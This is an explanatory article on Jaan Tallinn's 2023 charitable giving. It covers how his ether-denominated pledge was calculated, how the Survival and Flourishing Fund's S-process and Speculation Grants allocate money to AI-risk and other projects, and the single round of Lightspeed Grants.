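# Jaan Tallinn's 2023 philanthropy: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and direct giving

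## What did Tallinn report for 2023, and how did it compare with his pledge?

Jaan Tallinn, born in 1972, is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist who gives mainly to reduce the risk that advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence, wipes out humanity. He co-founded Kazaa, a file-sharing service, and was a founding engineer of Skype. He invested the money he made from Skype in technology start-ups, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google now owns. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune profile, reports that this investment first alarmed him about superhuman AI. His interest dates back to at least about 2010. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the moderator, Nathan Labenz, recalled meeting him eight years earlier, around the time Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit event, when he had only recently finished with Skype. Tallinn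 later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

A reader asked Tallinn whether he had lost interest in longevity research, which he had funded before. He replied in the comments on *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that he had always ranked human life extension below "civilisation's life extension", his phrase for reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse). He still thought both causes very important, and saw little conflict between them because they draw on different people. By May 2024 he was more urgent, and told another reader that the top priority should be to slow what he called the "extinction race".

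Some of the money Tallinn gives away comes from investments in AI. He was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and he has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Critics ask why he would finance a technology he fears. He answers that AI would have arrived at much the same speed without him, but he concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which he follows. Under that theory, a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, so worried investors can't each excuse their investments by saying that their own money makes no difference.

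Tallinn made his 2023 grants through three channels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gathers applications and recommends grants to donors, mainly Tallinn. Its evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do, and SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes an early version of this method. Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that ran a single round. The rest were direct grants, which Tallinn decided on himself.

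### The figures for 2023

On 20 May 2024 Tallinn published his 2023 results on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) reports that his donations funded $44 million of "endpoint grants" in 2023, or $43.2 million without software development and administrative costs. He had committed to $23.8 million for the year. The notice links to his philanthropy page, which lists each grant. A reader who sorted that list found that the largest was $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, about 6% of the total, so no single gift explains the size of the total.

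Tallinn uses "endpoint grant" to mean money that reaches a recipient, as distinct from money he moves into one of his giving vehicles. Measuring giving by endpoint grants is a stricter test, because a wealthy donor can count a large transfer to a foundation or donor-advised fund as charity years before any working organisation receives the money.

Tallinn's total for 2021 included $1.9 million to organisations that themselves make grants, among them the Long-Term Future Fund. He acknowledged that some of this probably did not belong in the total, but left it in because he was comfortably above his commitment either way. He also seems to count a grant in the year it is decided, even if the payment arrives later, since his count for early 2025 left out 2024 grants that had been slow to disburse.

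The 2023 headline figure of $44 million needs a similar qualification because, by Tallinn's own wording, it includes about $0.8 million for software and administration. The lower figure of $43.2 million is the better measure of what grantees received. The choice between them hardly affects the comparison with the pledge.

### Twenty thousand ether at the year's lowest price

The commitment dates from 2020, when Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a page setting out his giving policies and a concrete promise for the years 2020 to 2024. He expressed the promise in ether (ETH), the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. Each year he would make endpoint grants worth at least 20,000 ETH, valued at the lowest price ether touched in that year:

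commitment for the year = 20,000 × lowest ETH price in the year

The lowest price in 2023 was $1,190.03, and 20,000 times that is $23,800,600. The $44 million in grants was 1.85 times that amount, or 1.82 times without the software and administrative costs.

Tallinn's choice of ether as the unit was unsurprising. Kahn reported in 2020 that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and preferred to donate it in that form, because selling it first would have triggered capital gains tax and reduced the gift.

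Using the year's *lowest* ether price made Tallinn's pledge easier to meet, and his own figures show roughly how much easier. Ether trades around the clock, so its last price of 2023 was also its first price of 2024. Its lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so it cannot have ended 2023 below that. A pledge of 20,000 ETH at the closing price would therefore have required him to give at least $42 million for 2023, and his $44 million would have exceeded that by 5% at most. Had ether closed above $2,200, he would have fallen short. A pledge based on the year's average price would have required more than $23.8 million. If the average had been $1,645, for example, halfway between the 2023 low and $2,100, the commitment would have been $32.9 million and Tallinn would have exceeded it by about a third. He did give nearly double his pledge, but a good part of the margin comes from how he defined it.

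The most obvious reason to tie a pledge to the year's lowest price is that the donor can always afford it. Whenever in the year he sells 20,000 ether, he gets at least the promised sum (before fees and tax), because he cannot have sold below the year's low. Under a pledge based on the closing price, a donor who sold 20,000 ether in March to pay for grants would owe twice what he raised if the price had doubled by December.

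The rule also makes planning easier. The lowest price so far cannot rise during the year, so from January onwards the donor knows the most he can owe. Grantmaking is slow, and a pledge that rose whenever the ether price did would push a donor to spend faster than anyone could evaluate applications. When Tallinn reported his 2021 results, he remarked that SFF's process alone could not handle the amount of money involved if the ether price held.

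Tallinn had to allow for large swings in the price of ether, as one of his own gifts shows. In January 2018 he donated 350 ether to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on AI safety. Kahn valued the gift at about $434,000, or $1,240 per coin. Tallinn's figures for 2020 imply that ether's low that year was roughly $110, at which price the same 350 coins were worth less than $40,000.

Under the minimum-price rule, a temporary rise in the price of ether does not increase what the donor owes. If the price stays up, the next year's minimum rises and the donor owes more then. This happened after 2023. A closing-price rule would have required Tallinn to give at least $42 million for that year, and his commitment for 2024 was exactly $42 million.

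### The five-year record

Tallinn published a similar notice for every year of the pledge. The table lists his figures, and the last column gives the minimum possible value of 20,000 ETH at the end of each year, calculated as above from the following year's low.

| Year | Lowest ETH price | Commitment | Reported grants | Grants ÷ commitment | 20,000 ETH at year's end, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
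| 2020 | about $110 (implied) | about $2.2M (implied) | $4.3M | about 2 | $14.4M |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.53 | $19.9M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M | 1.16 | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | 1.85 | $42.0M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0M | $51M | 1.21 | not known |

For 2020, Tallinn wrote only that he had exceeded his minimum commitment "by about 2x", so the commitment and price in that row are calculated backward from $4.3 million. Excluding all $1.9 million meant for re-granting would lower the 2021 ratio to 1.40.

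Tallinn's headline figures for 2023 and 2024 treat overhead differently. The 2023 figure of $44 million includes about $0.8 million of administrative overhead and philanthropic software, whereas *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* gives $51 million for endpoint grants alone and lists $2.0 million of such costs separately. Endpoint grants grew 18%, from $43.2 million to $51 million; comparing the headline figures directly gives 16%. Overhead more than doubled but remained under 4% of the combined total.

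Tallinn met the pledge in all five years. In total he reported about $144 million of grants against commitments of roughly $102 million, and nearly half of the excess came in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023 his commitment rose by a fifth, to $23.8 million, while his grants almost doubled, so the pledge can't explain the jump. In 2022 and 2024 his grants exceeded the minimum by no more than about a fifth, and the pledge may well have had some influence on how much he gave in those years.

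The last column compares his grants with a hypothetical pledge of 20,000 ETH at closing prices. His grants for 2020 would have covered less than a third of that obligation, and those for 2022 would have fallen slightly short. This shows that the ratios in the table measure his giving against a deliberately cautious floor, not that he broke any promise. He might have given more under a different rule. The ratios are weak evidence of his generosity relative to his means, and there is little other evidence. Kahn cites an estimate of $900 million for Tallinn's fortune in 2019, but ether's lowest price rose almost twentyfold between 2020 and 2024, so that figure is no guide to what he could afford in 2023.

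Tallinn left a "substantial charitable project" out of his 2021 figures and said he might report it retroactively, either the next year or in 2024. He did not mention it again in his notices for 2022, 2023 or 2024. It is unclear whether any later total includes some of that money. If none does, the five-year sum is too low.

### After the pledge

Tallinn closed the five-year pledge with the 2024 notice, which he posted in April 2025. He named two sums in place of a new formula: more than $4 million in endpoint grants already made in the first quarter of 2025, and at least $10 million promised to SFF's grant round for that year. The round went ahead with Tallinn as the donor and used twelve evaluators in three tracks, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

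Those two sums come to about $14 million, a third of the 2024 commitment, but they were a minimum for a year that had barely begun, not a full budget. A lack of demand was certainly not the constraint. Tallinn described SFF's money as "ridiculously contested" when explaining an experiment with matching pledges, an optional arrangement meant to encourage applicants to raise funds from other donors too.

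A reader of the 2024 notice asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving the rest away, given how soon he thought transformative AI might arrive. He said he had none. He explained that his timelines were quite uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not at all obvious to him what to spend it on. The answer is candid but slightly odd for a donor who wants to slow the AI race quickly.

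In February 2026 the newest overview on his LessWrong page was still the one for 2024. The lack of a 2025 overview by then means little, since he had published all five of his overviews between late April and late May. Later in 2026 TIME put him on its list of influential philanthropists. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* credits him with helping to direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF. That figure is close to the five-year pledge total in the table, but the pledge total includes Lightspeed and direct grants, while the SFF figure is not limited to the pledge years.

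## How did the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its 2023 grants, and who received them?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because the donors it advises, called Funders, make the final decisions. In both 2023 rounds, the Funders were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Their priorities guide SFF's evaluators, called Recommenders, who can and sometimes do back work outside those priorities.

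### The S-process, step by step

The S in "S-Process" stands for "simulation". Six Recommenders took part in each 2023 round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) outlines their work. Each Recommender first wrote a marginal value function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downward, since the first $100,000 might keep a laboratory open while the fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

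Zvi (2024), a blogger who served as a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, recalls in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that at first he could shape these curves only by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and the bend in between. This rewarded large requests. If value falls in a straight line to zero, the next dollar for an applicant who can use $100,000 is worth half as much once it has received $50,000, but for one who can use $500,000 it is worth only a tenth less. By 2024 Recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, which let them mark the first $100,000 as urgent and the rest as nearly worthless. The change came between the 2021 and 2024 rounds, so the 2023 Recommenders may have used either version.

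Software then allocates the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2024. The Recommenders take turns, and each step goes to the applicant that ranks highest on that Recommender's curves, given what every applicant has already received.

In an invented example, the Funder lets two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each allocate $200,000 in steps of $100,000. The applicants are a laboratory, a policy group and a seed vault. Each cell gives the values of the applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

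| Recommender | Laboratory | Policy group | Seed vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 8, 7, 1 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she rates at 10.
2. Ben rates the laboratory's second $100,000 at 5, the policy group's first at 5 and the vault's first at 8. He picks the vault.
3. Ana rates the laboratory's second $100,000 at 8 and the policy group's first at 9. She picks the policy group.
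4. Ben rates the vault's second $100,000 at 7, above anything else on offer, and picks it again.

The vault ends up with $200,000, half of the money, even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the software had averaged the two sets of numbers, the vault's first $100,000 would have scored only 4, and all four steps would have gone to the laboratory and the policy group.

Recommenders see a provisional result like this one and vote on which applicants to discuss. They can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. If Ana persuaded Ben that the vault could not use a second $100,000, and he cut its value from 7 to 2, his last turn would go to the laboratory.

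Funders have their own curves, which show how much they want to defer to each Recommender. Suppose the Funder trusted Ana with $300,000 and Ben with $100,000. The laboratory would get $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each. Ben's favourite would still get its first step of funding, and would lose it only if the Funder gave Ben nothing. In 2023 the Funders could also adjust the final amounts and make grants that had not been endorsed in the process.

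Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped build the S-process, thinks it is important that the Funder decides last. He explained in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen, that a donor can see which grants another million dollars would produce before committing the money. A donor who joins therefore needs far less trust than one who endows a foundation and hires staff to run it.

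Habryka also wants Funders to watch for Recommenders who deliberately underrate an organisation that they expect someone else to pay for. Ben could do this in the invented example if he moves first and really values the laboratory's first $100,000 at 9. If he writes 9, he pays for it himself and the vault gets $100,000. If he writes 6, Ana pays for the laboratory and the vault gets $200,000.

### One enthusiast against five sceptics

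SFF acknowledges that its method favours grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that all of them like. Zvi concludes that applicants should find a "champion".

There is a good argument for this, since much of the most valuable work in a speculative field looks unpromising to most people at first, and a committee that needs agreement will tend to fund whatever is familiar. Zvi complains that even under the S-process it is hard to get people to back abstract mathematics, or policy work that will probably fail but might matter enormously. A majority rule would presumably make it harder.

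The argument for consensus is strongest when a grant could do harm. In the example, Ana's zeros would have had the same effect whether she thought the vault useless or dangerous. Even if five Recommenders believe a project is harmful, the sixth can still fund it unless they change that person's mind or the Funder intervenes. SFF lets Recommenders publicly disown a grant, which adds an asterisk to the listing but does not stop the payment. Neither 2023 round had any asterisks. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own legal rules, had two asterisks and still received a recommendation of $119,000.

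The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) moved slightly towards consensus that year. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), SFF added a simulated Recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. This "synthetic mean" allocated $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended, about 9%. That seems a sensible hedge because it guarantees some money to applicants whom everybody likes moderately, but it gives opponents no veto, so it does little to prevent harmful grants.

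The method also depends on how well the enthusiasts know the projects they are backing. Zvi had well over 100 applications in 2024 and read most of them once. Even the strongest candidates mostly got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, and he admits that this favours insiders.

Outsiders can't check how far any of this affected the 2023 grants. Three of the six first-round Recommenders agreed to let SFF name them: Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician; Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher; and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI. The other three are anonymous. SFF published amounts without reasons, and described the purpose of almost every grant as "general support". It also didn't publish how many Recommenders supported each grant, so a large one may have had the support of all six or only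 one.

### The first round: $20.5 million

SFF had expected to distribute about $10 million in the first round, but the 30 grants on its list add up to $20,541,000. The eight grants that exceeded $1 million make up 63% of that total.

| Recipient | Recommended | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $3,247,000 | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities; now the independent organisation METR |
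| FAR AI | $2,028,000 | AI safety research |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | Runs LessWrong |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | Research on preventing severe suffering in the long-term future |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | A website where users bet on future events |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $1,159,000 | Plans for feeding people if a catastrophe destroys harvests |
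| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | AI safety research |
| FAR AI, for FAR Labs | $1,063,000 | Shared offices for AI safety researchers |

FAR AI's two grants totaled $3,091,000, nearly as much as the evaluations team received. Most of the remaining money also went to AI work, including $631,000 for BERI's collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and $274,000 for Roman Yampolskiy's research group at the University of Louisville.

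ALLFED and Manifold were among several recipients outside the field. A team studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, received $700,000 for its work in George Church's laboratory at the Wyss Institute. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, received $565,000, and the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies received $379,000. The Charter Cities Institute received $315,000, and fp21, a group that wants to reform how American foreign policy is made, received $172,000. Together with ALLFED and Manifold, these five received about $4.5 million, or 22% of the round. A process that needed broad agreement among people worried about AI might well have dropped several of the seven.

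Some recipients had close ties to SFF. Habryka leads Lightcone, and Critch was connected with both partners in the BERI collaboration. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but outsiders cannot judge how the process handled these ties because half the Recommenders were anonymous and no reasons are on record.

The total is not all Tallinn's money either, since FLI was also a Funder, and SFF did not list their amounts separately. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023), a copy of the list posted on 30 April. That copy has only 29 grants. The missing one, $460,000 for a programme called PIBBSS, appears to have been added later, and SFF warns that its lists can change.

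### Speculation Grants: money before the verdict

An S-process round takes months, so SFF also offers Speculation Grants, which one person can approve, for applicants who can't wait. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* dates the programme to 2022, when SFF chose about 20 volunteers and gave them a combined budget of about $4 million, all of it from Tallinn. By February 2025 there were about 40 of these "Speculators", with a combined budget of roughly $20 million. They included Critch, Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

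A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If an applicant has already received Y dollars and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

so the applicant ends up with the larger of the two amounts. In the first 2023 round, the AI Objectives Institute had an advance of $140,000 and a recommendation of $492,000, which left $352,000 to pay. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that studies AI policy, had already received $315,000 when the Recommenders settled on $116,000. It kept the whole advance. Eleven of the 30 grants had advances, worth $2.17 million in total, and GovAI's was the only one that exceeded the recommendation. Its extra $199,000 brings the first round to $20.74 million, which fits the $21 million that SFF reports as distributed.

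Speculators never own the money, but they have a reason to choose carefully, because the next round determines how much they can give away afterwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains the method with a Speculator called Alice. She has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000. After the round, SFF uses the Recommenders' curves to value her grant on a scale where the best dollar of the round is worth $1. If Alice is also a Recommender, her own curves don't count. Tallinn decides how much to return to all the Speculators together, and each gets a share in proportion to the value of their grants:

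amount returned = value of the grant × (total Tallinn returns ÷ total value of all grants)

In the example, Alice's grant is worth $33,000 and Tallinn returns three times the total value, so Alice gets back $99,000 and has a new budget of $249,000. If he had returned only the total value, her budget would have been $183,000. Her budget therefore depends on how much he wants to fund fast grants as well as on her own judgement. SFF does not describe a way to record a negative value, so a grant that did serious damage would reduce a Speculator's budget no more than one that achieved nothing.

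### The second round: $9.2 million inside a $21.3 million total

Applications for the second round closed on 27 June 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) invited applications from for-profit companies for the first time, offering grants for charitable purposes with no shares in return. Tallinn, not FLI, would pay for these grants through the company that builds SFF's software, then called Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC).

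The round's published total of $21.29 million looks almost identical to the first round's $21 million, but less than half of it came from SFF's own evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) breaks it down as follows:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recommended by SFF's S-process | $9.16M |
| Recommended by Lightspeed Grants | $9.62M |
| Paid above those recommendations | $2.51M |
| Total | $21.29M |

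Lightspeed Grants was running at the same time with different evaluators. Tallinn was the largest Funder of both programs, and many applicants had applied to both, so two groups working separately could easily have paid for the same thing twice. He asked SFF to include Lightspeed's results, so SFF waited until Lightspeed's amounts were final and entered them into its simulation. An applicant with Lightspeed money started further down its curve, where each additional dollar was worth less.

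Of the $9.16 million, $7.10 million came from Tallinn through SFF and $0.51 million through SFC. The SFC money went only to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which is an advocacy group rather than an ordinary business. Opening the round to companies therefore changed little at first. Manifold Markets, a company, had already received its first-round grant through an affiliated charity.

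FLI supplied the remaining $1.55 million in four grants. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $769,000, and the rest went to The Future Society, Oxford China Policy Lab and AI Impacts. Tallinn's process recommended only $11,000 for The Future Society and $1,000 for Oxford China Policy Lab, both of which were receiving substantial funding from FLI.

Grants to the 34 recipients averaged about $270,000, down from $685,000 in the first round in the spring. The largest recommendation was $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had received only $22,000 in the first round. SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, received $803,000, and SecureBio, another biosecurity group, received $548,000. Smaller amounts went to the Center for Election Science ($96,000), the Earth Law Center ($24,000) and The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter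 ($24,000).

Of the $2.51 million paid above the recommendations, $1.73 million came from seven Speculation Grants and the rest from a grant to MIT that Tallinn had decided on alone. The largest excess among the Speculation Grants was for a training programme for new alignment researchers, then called SERI MATS, which had an advance of $885,000 while SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $346,000. In the first round, advances had exceeded recommendations by only $199,000. The second-round Recommenders had much less money to allocate, which alone would have caused more advances to exceed the recommendations, though the Speculators may also have become less careful.

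### SFF's growth after 2023

SFF switched to one main round a year in 2024, with Tallinn as the only Funder, and expected it to distribute $19.86 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a separate $4.1 million round that year for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are safety mechanisms built into AI chips. In 2025 the recommendations rose to $34.33 million. SFF says about $9.7 million of that was conditional on recipients meeting the terms of matching pledges.

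The 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's $14–28 million estimate. It had a second large donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had long given through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The grants SFF lists for the round add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was roughly what he had committed in 2025, so nearly all the growth from 2025 came from Moskovitz.

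## What did Lightspeed Grants add, and why was there only one round?

On 7 June 2023, while SFF's second round was still open, Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants, a competing programme that also had Tallinn as its main donor. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had spent more than five years making grants for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds work on existential risk. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), Habryka complained that application forms were needlessly complicated and that applicants could wait months without an update. He also described donors playing "donor-chicken", in which each waited to see whether another would pay first, while the organisation that needed the money could not plan.

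Habryka thought donors were badly served too. They could fund their friends, set up a foundation, or give money to a fund like the LTFF and learn little about where it went. Lightspeed let them read the applications, decide which evaluators to trust, and change or withdraw their contribution after seeing the evaluations.

The budget was $5 million. Applicants could request from $5,000 to $5 million, on a form that Lightcone expected to take one or two hours. Lightcone also ran weekly video calls for people likely to procrastinate or overthink the application. Individuals could apply, and so could projects without a charity behind them. Hack Club Bank would receive the money for those projects if necessary. Habryka mainly wanted projects that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, prevent new pathogens, improve the reasoning of powerful decision-makers, or uncover ideas that could change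 everyone else's priorities.

He described Lightspeed as a kind of SFF spin-off, intended partly to make different ways of distributing Tallinn's money compete. None of its roughly five evaluators served in SFF's neighbouring rounds, so a project that applied to both had two separate chances of funding.

Applicants in a hurry could ask for a venture grant, Lightspeed's equivalent of a Speculation Grant. Lightcone borrowed SFF's Speculators for this and let them spend their existing balances on Lightspeed applicants. Habryka planned to recruit a separate group for later rounds.

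### Spending, refunding and spending again

Lightspeed's evaluators drew value curves much as SFF's did, and its funders set a budget for each evaluator. The software then repeated a cycle:

1. Each evaluator spends the whole budget as if nobody else were giving.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, they split the cost and get the rest back.
3. Each spends the refund on the next-best option, again ignoring the others.
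4. The cycle repeats until the refunds are negligible.

In Habryka's example, four evaluators each give $1,000 to the same project. The project needs only $1,000 in total, so each evaluator pays $250 and gets $750 back.

If each evaluator had only $1,000 to spend in total, then in the second cycle two would choose a podcast, one a workshop and one a translator.

| Cycle | Project | Evaluators giving | Each gives | Project receives | Each gets back |
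|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared first choice | 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $750 |
| 2 | Podcast | 2 | $750 | $750 | $375 |
| 2 | Workshop | 1 | $750 | $750 | $0 |
| 2 | Translator | 1 | $750 | $750 | $0 |

The four projects now have $3,250 of the original $4,000, and the podcast's two supporters have $375 each to spend in a third cycle. If they choose different projects, this spends the remaining money and the process ends. If all four evaluators had agreed every time, each refund would have been three-quarters of the previous one, falling from $750 to $562.50 and eventually to about $56 after ten cycles.

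This method reduces donor-chicken among the evaluators but does not remove it. Under SFF's turn-taking, someone who hides their enthusiasm for a project that others will fund saves the full cost of a turn. Here, an evaluator who pretended not to like the shared first choice would save only $250, and the other three would pay about $333 each. Habryka called the method's assumptions "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

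### Ninety-five grants

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling roughly $150 million at applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. Habryka said he had found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and thought he could have found another $5–10 million with more time.

The evaluators recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly double the planned $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 95 Lightspeed grants alongside its own second-round results, in two tranches. The first tranche totals $5.67 million for 68 recipients. More money then arrived, and Lightcone reversed some of its rejections. The second tranche added $3.95 million, which increased many of the existing grants and funded 27 new recipients, including the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

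| Recipient, as SFF lists it | Total recommended | First tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | $438,000 |
| FAR AI | $472,577 | $411,600 |
| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $195,500 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $197,659 | $69,600 |
| Raffel Alignment Methods Review | $111,000 | $0 |
| Van Nostrand Vegan Nutrition | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Wiebe Replication Crisis | $16,800 | $15,800 |
| Vymenets Translations | $7,300 | $4,300 |
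| Filan AI Risk Podcast | $2,200 | $1,200 |
| Hiremath Interpretability Tools | $1,000 | $0 |

Sixty-six of the 95 grants were for less than $100,000, and the median was $54,900. About half are listed under a person's surname. Lightspeed therefore reached many people whom SFF's evaluators mostly did not reach. Those evaluators recommended about $270,000 per recipient in the same round. Lightspeed also funded a few campaigners for a halt to AI development. However, most of the money went to larger projects, as the 29 grants of $100,000 or more made up 73% of the total.

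The small grants are hard to judge from the public list because, for 68 of the 95, SFF gives only a short title and refers readers to a Lightspeed announcement for the grant's purpose.

Some of the recommended money never went out because Speculation Grants replaced it. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, shows how this worked. Lightspeed recommended $438,000 in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second, while SFF's Recommenders recommended nothing. Orthogonal also had a Speculation Grant of $275,000. Under SFF's rule for such cases, the Speculation Grant replaced the second tranche but not the first:

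$438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000

If SFF had deducted the advance from everything Lightspeed recommended, Orthogonal would have received $493,000. The same rule applied to three other recipients, and across all four it replaced about $0.45 million of Lightspeed's recommendations, leaving roughly $9.2 million to pay. Lightcone Infrastructure later said on a fundraising page that about $8 million was distributed, and Habryka has also said about $10 million, so SFF's itemised list is the better guide.

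### Were the decisions fast?

Lightcone promised venture applicants an answer within 14 days of submitting. Everyone else would hear within 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. One of Habryka's colleagues at LessWrong suggested calling the program "Quite Fast Grants" and reserving the name "Lightspeed" for money that arrives in about a day.

In an online discussion with Habryka after the round, JJ Hepburn recalled that decisions took much longer than expected but were still fairly quick overall. Hepburn praised the communication and wanted another round, but thought the S-process was an odd choice for a fast programme because one missing input can delay every grant. Habryka replied that Lightcone had kept to its timelines or extended them by perhaps only a week or two, and that everyone had heard back about fast grants within two weeks.

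The surviving dates mostly support him on the main round. On 29 July, Lightcone told a group of applicants to expect final decisions around 14 August and payments by the end of the month. It sent at least one decision on 8 August, slightly later than "the start of August" but well within 60 days of the 6 July deadline. SFF, whose second round had closed nine days before Lightspeed's, said it was aiming to distribute its money by the end of September.

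His claim about the venture grants is more doubtful. The 29 July email went to more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for both a venture grant and the full round, and told them that the time for venture grants was over. Lightcone had promised them an answer within 14 days, so even someone who applied on the last day should have had one by 20 July. Unless these applicants had already received an answer, Lightcone was at least nine days late.

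Lightcone also lost touch with at least one applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria and wrote months later that they had never received a decision. Habryka found that the email of 8 August had bounced.

### Why Lightcone did not run it again

The launch post said there would "probably" be more money in future rounds. When a reader later asked whether the programme would run again soon, Habryka answered "Probably not" and pointed to a prediction market with a 30% chance of a second round by the end of 2024.

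Habryka has since said that for the first round, Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He thought resuming regular rounds would be unsustainable without roughly $500,000 a year. That is about 5% of what Lightspeed recommended in 2023, which does not seem excessive for reading 600 applications. But he found that donors who would fund grants were much less willing to fund the work of choosing them.

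Open Philanthropy, then one of Lightcone's largest funders, told Habryka that it would fund only LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) broadly supports this account. It describes $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a final "exit grant" of $370,000 for everything else. Lightcone could have asked Lightspeed's donors for money through the programme, but Habryka was uncomfortable with the obvious conflict of interest, and Lightcone received nothing from the round.

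The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, made matters worse. FTX's charitable arm had funded Lightcone, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sued to recover the money. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal, Habryka writes that Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on lawyers. The case took up most of his energy in 2023, the year of the Lightspeed round. Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million.

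The lawsuit and the loss of funders are enough to explain why Lightcone stopped when it did, but not fully why Lightspeed stayed closed. By late 2024 Lightcone had settled the case, and Habryka was writing that the programme could grow to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but there is no sign of a second round in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 Lightcone did less work on grantmaking systems, again for lack of money, though it took in an existing fund for AI risk. *Find funding fast* (2026), a list of quick sources of money for AI safety from the funding platform Manifund, recommends several newer programmes and does not mention Lightspeed.

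### Lightcone as a recipient of Tallinn's money

Lightcone helped distribute Tallinn's money and also depended on it, because it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for its own funding. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $1 million from Tallinn to Lightcone. In 2023 SFF recommended another $1,733,000 in the first round and $410,000 in the second. According to a reader who ranked the grants in Tallinn's 2023 overview, the first-round grant was his third-largest of the year. The two 2023 grants together equal about 5% of his $43.2 million in endpoint grants.

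SFF tries to limit this conflict. Habryka says it strictly excludes Recommenders with personal ties to an applicant, and that about half of the Recommenders have typically been barred from recommending Lightcone. He presents this as a disadvantage, because the system rewards enthusiasts and an applicant loses money when its friends can't vote. It is also a safeguard, and a stronger one than an outsider would expect from SFF's published lists.

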